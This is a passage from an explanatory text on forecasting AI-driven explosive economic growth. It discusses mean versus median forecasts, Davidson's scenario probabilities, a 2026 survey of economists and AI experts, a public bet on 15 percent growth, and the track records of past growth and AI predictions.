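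The mean is also very sensitive to the numbers a forecaster knows least about. If the chance of the fast case is 1 percent, with the difference added to the 2 percent case, the mean falls to 2.7. If growth in the fast case is 30 percent, the mean rises to 37. If growth is 20 percent for only ten years and then drops back to 2 percent, the mean is 2.1. The median is 1.6 in all these versions.

A finance ministry that planned around the mean forecast could make a serious mistake. Suppose a government owes one year's GDP, pays a real interest rate of 3 percent and borrows only to pay the interest. After 25 years its debt has slightly more than doubled. That is only 32 percent of the mean forecast for GDP, which looks very safe, but it is 128 percent of GDP in the slow case, which has an 80 percent chance. The ministry should look at the median and the bad cases, because it cannot use the wealth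 of the fast case to pay its debts in the slow one.

The mean is more useful to someone who will receive a fixed share of future output and values every dollar equally, such as a charity deciding how long to hold shares before giving the money away. Most people value an extra dollar less when they are richer. If each doubling of income is equally valuable to them, the gamble in the table is worth the same as a guaranteed rise to 2.2 times today's output. If they are more cautious (η = 2 in the earlier theory of saving), the equivalent is 1.8 times. An unlikely boom matters much less to a household deciding how much to save than the mean suggests.

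Regulators, electricity planners and people working on AI safety need to know how likely the fast case is and what could go wrong in it. A 5 percent chance of an economy that doubles every four years justifies some preparation, even though it leaves the median forecast unchanged. The case for preparing is stronger when preparation is cheap or takes a long time.

### How Davidson combined three views

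In a 2021 study, Davidson tried to estimate the probability of a break without relying on any one method. The study describes three "stories". In the standard story, growth continues roughly as it has since 1900, or slows. In the explosive story, the acceleration of the past 10,000 years resumes. In the ignorance story, growth has sped up before for reasons nobody fully understands, so ruling out another acceleration would be a mistake.

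On the historical data alone, Davidson would give both trends some weight. The recent data are better, so the standard story should count for more in near-term forecasts, and the explosive story should gain weight over longer periods. To illustrate this numerically, Davidson built a model that starts from today's growth rate. It randomly picks one of the changes in growth that occurred each time world output rose by 60 percent in the past, with recent changes more likely to be picked. It then multiplies the current growth rate by that change and repeats the process.

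This model gives a 10 percent chance of explosive growth by 2036, a 50 percent chance by 2093, and a 15 percent chance that it never happens. The median in Roodman's model is 2043. Most of the 50-year difference comes from treating today's slower growth as lasting rather than temporary. Unlike methods that assume a constant trend, this model can produce both a break and a slowdown. But it relies on the doubtful ancient data, and it measures changes as ratios, which leads to much earlier explosions than measuring them in percentage points.

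For an overall estimate, Davidson relied more on economic theory and on forecasts of AI:

1. There is about a 45 percent chance that by 2080 AI will be able to do anything a top human worker could do remotely.
2. If so, there is an 80 percent chance that such AI would tend to cause explosive growth, and a 75 percent chance that no unexpected bottleneck would stop it. Together these give 60 percent.
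3. Multiplying 45 by 60 percent gives 27 percent. A 2 percent chance of explosive growth without such AI adds about one point.

After rounding, Davidson assigns a probability of about 30 percent to world output per person growing by over 30 percent a year for more than ten years, beginning before 2100. Davidson assigns 8 percent to a smaller but lasting increase in growth to more than 5 percent a year, 25 percent to growth near its recent rate, and 40 percent to growth below 1.5 percent a year. The probabilities add up to slightly more than 100 percent because of rounding. Slower growth is the most likely outcome, mainly because Davidson expects a shortage of new researchers if AI does not replace people.

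In the study's main text, Davidson claims only that the probability is above 10 percent, and he writes that on another day his estimate could have been as low as 15 percent or as high as 60. The first step, the 45 percent chance of such AI, is the most out of date because Davidson made the estimate before the release of ChatGPT. Readers can apply his method correctly and get different results. Someone who now puts the chance of such AI at 80 percent would get about 48 percent, while someone who keeps the original 45 percent but shares Clancy's doubts about what full automation would do to growth would get 5 to 10 percent.

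### What economists and AI experts expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on these two questions. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the researchers surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy organisations, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The survey took about eight hours on average. Only about 3 percent of the economists and AI experts contacted finished it, so the participants may be unusual, though the researchers weighted the economists' answers to match those invited.

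Participants gave probabilities for three levels of AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and can do years of research in months or days. An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as a person.

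Economists on average gave the rapid scenario a 14 percent chance, the moderate one 47 percent and the slow one 39 percent. Their growth forecasts barely moved. The table shows each group's median forecast of annual growth in total US GDP, averaged over five years:

| | 2025–29 | 2025–29, rapid AI | 2045–49 | 2045–49, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
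| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The economists' growth forecast of 2.5 percent is higher than most official forecasts, which are around 2 percent for the late 2020s. They said rapid AI progress would have only a small effect because electricity and computers took decades to spread, chips and power are scarce, the population is ageing and there are trade wars. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports that some also pointed out that no developed economy has ever sustained double-digit growth.

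A median doesn't show how likely extreme outcomes are, as in the mixture above. When Karger and colleagues combined the economists' individual probability distributions, the chance of growth above 10 percent in 2045–49 was about 1 percent overall and about 5 percent given rapid AI progress. For AI experts, the chance given rapid progress was about 10 percent. The study can't distinguish 12 percent growth from 30 percent growth, because it capped the distributions at 10 percent.

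In the survey's rapid scenario, economists expect growth of 3.3 percent in 2025–29. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, growth averages about 7 percent over the six years to 2030. AI is more capable in the survey's scenario, which includes robots, so much of the difference must come from how quickly people would put the technology to use.

To measure this kind of disagreement, Karger and colleagues divided the variation in economists' growth forecasts for 2030 into four parts. About 79 percent was each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a given scenario, and 5 percent was uncertainty about which scenario would happen. Disagreement between economists about growth in a given scenario accounted for 16 percent, and disagreement about how likely the scenarios were for 0.3 percent. They concluded that economists disagree mainly about AI's economic effects, contrary to the economist Tom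 Cunningham, who had argued that the dispute was about AI's abilities.

This finding is convincing for the economists surveyed, though it has limits. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that two people could imagine quite different AI systems when they read the same scenario, and the method would count that as disagreement about economics. The scenarios also end in 2030, so in the forecasts for 2050, two economists who agree about AI in 2030 but expect very different AI in 2045 would appear to disagree about its effects. The finding also may not hold for the wider debate, because the survey may have missed the people with the most extreme expectations for AI.

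The survey screen also showed past growth prominently, which could have pulled forecasts towards the trend. Davidson found the same weakness in the earlier survey.

### A bet on 15 percent growth

*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms of a bet that five people made on the platform X in August 2026. William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen win if US real GDP per person grows by at least 15 percent within a year by the end of 2033. They staked $60,000 in total, and Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 against them, $40,000 of it from Moll.

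To meet the condition, GDP per person in some quarter must be at least 15 percent higher than in every quarter that came a year or more before it. A rebound from a deep recession therefore doesn't count. Only human beings count as part of the population, even if official statistics later define it differently. The bet ends as soon as official figures meet the condition, and the stakes rise with consumer prices. Nobody has put the money in escrow, so each side has to trust the other to pay. If MacAskill wins, Moll will send the $40,000 to a charity that MacAskill chooses.

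At odds of 4 to 1, a bettor who cares only about expected dollars would take the fast-growth side if they think its chance is above 20 percent. But a dollar may be worth less in a booming economy. If it is worth half as much to the bettors there, the break-even probability rises to 33 percent. The odds therefore roughly indicate where five people's beliefs differ, but don't show that anyone's best estimate is 20 percent.

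The bet also covers only an extreme kind of break. Growth in Anthropic's extreme scenario would be just fast enough for MacAskill's side to win. Moll's side would still win if the economy grew by 10 percent a year from 2028, even though that would break with a century and a half of steady growth. It would also win if growth were 4 to 5 percent, which Moll and Imas consider a reasonable baseline given their five conditions for anything faster. A win for Moll's side would therefore be evidence against a sudden explosion by 2033, but little evidence for or against slower accelerations.

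### Track records

People who predicted an end to growth have often been wrong. In 1938 the economist Alvin Hansen warned the American Economic Association that the United States faced lasting stagnation, because population growth was slowing and too few new industries were available to invest in. Output per worker then grew by 2.7 percent a year between 1947 and 1967, faster than in the other postwar periods described earlier.

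Predictions of a new era have done no better. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person could do. In the late 1990s, many commentators thought computers had created a "new economy". TFP growth rose by about 0.65 percentage points, according to an estimate that Karger and colleagues cite, but the improvement faded within a decade. Von Foerster's date for infinite population, 13 November 2026, has now passed.

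These failures favour forecasts close to the trend, but a forecaster can build a good record just by always predicting no change. If a break has a 20 percent chance in any 25-year period, a forecaster who always gives it no chance will be right four times out of five. The long US record doesn't show that breaks are especially rare either, because, as calculated earlier, 150 steady years could occur even if they weren't.

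Recent forecasts of AI itself have been wrong in the opposite direction, underestimating progress. In 2021 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best AI score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The forecasters expected about 13 percent by mid-2022, and the score was 50 percent. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI about a 2 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it about 9 percent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

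These misses are a reason to raise forecasts of what AI will be able to do, though both examples come from mathematics. They are less direct evidence about GDP, because an AI can solve olympiad problems without making any business more productive. If the economists in Karger's survey raised the chance of rapid progress from 14 to 50 percent without changing their views about AI's effects, their growth forecast for 2025–29 would rise only from about 2.5 to 2.8 percent.
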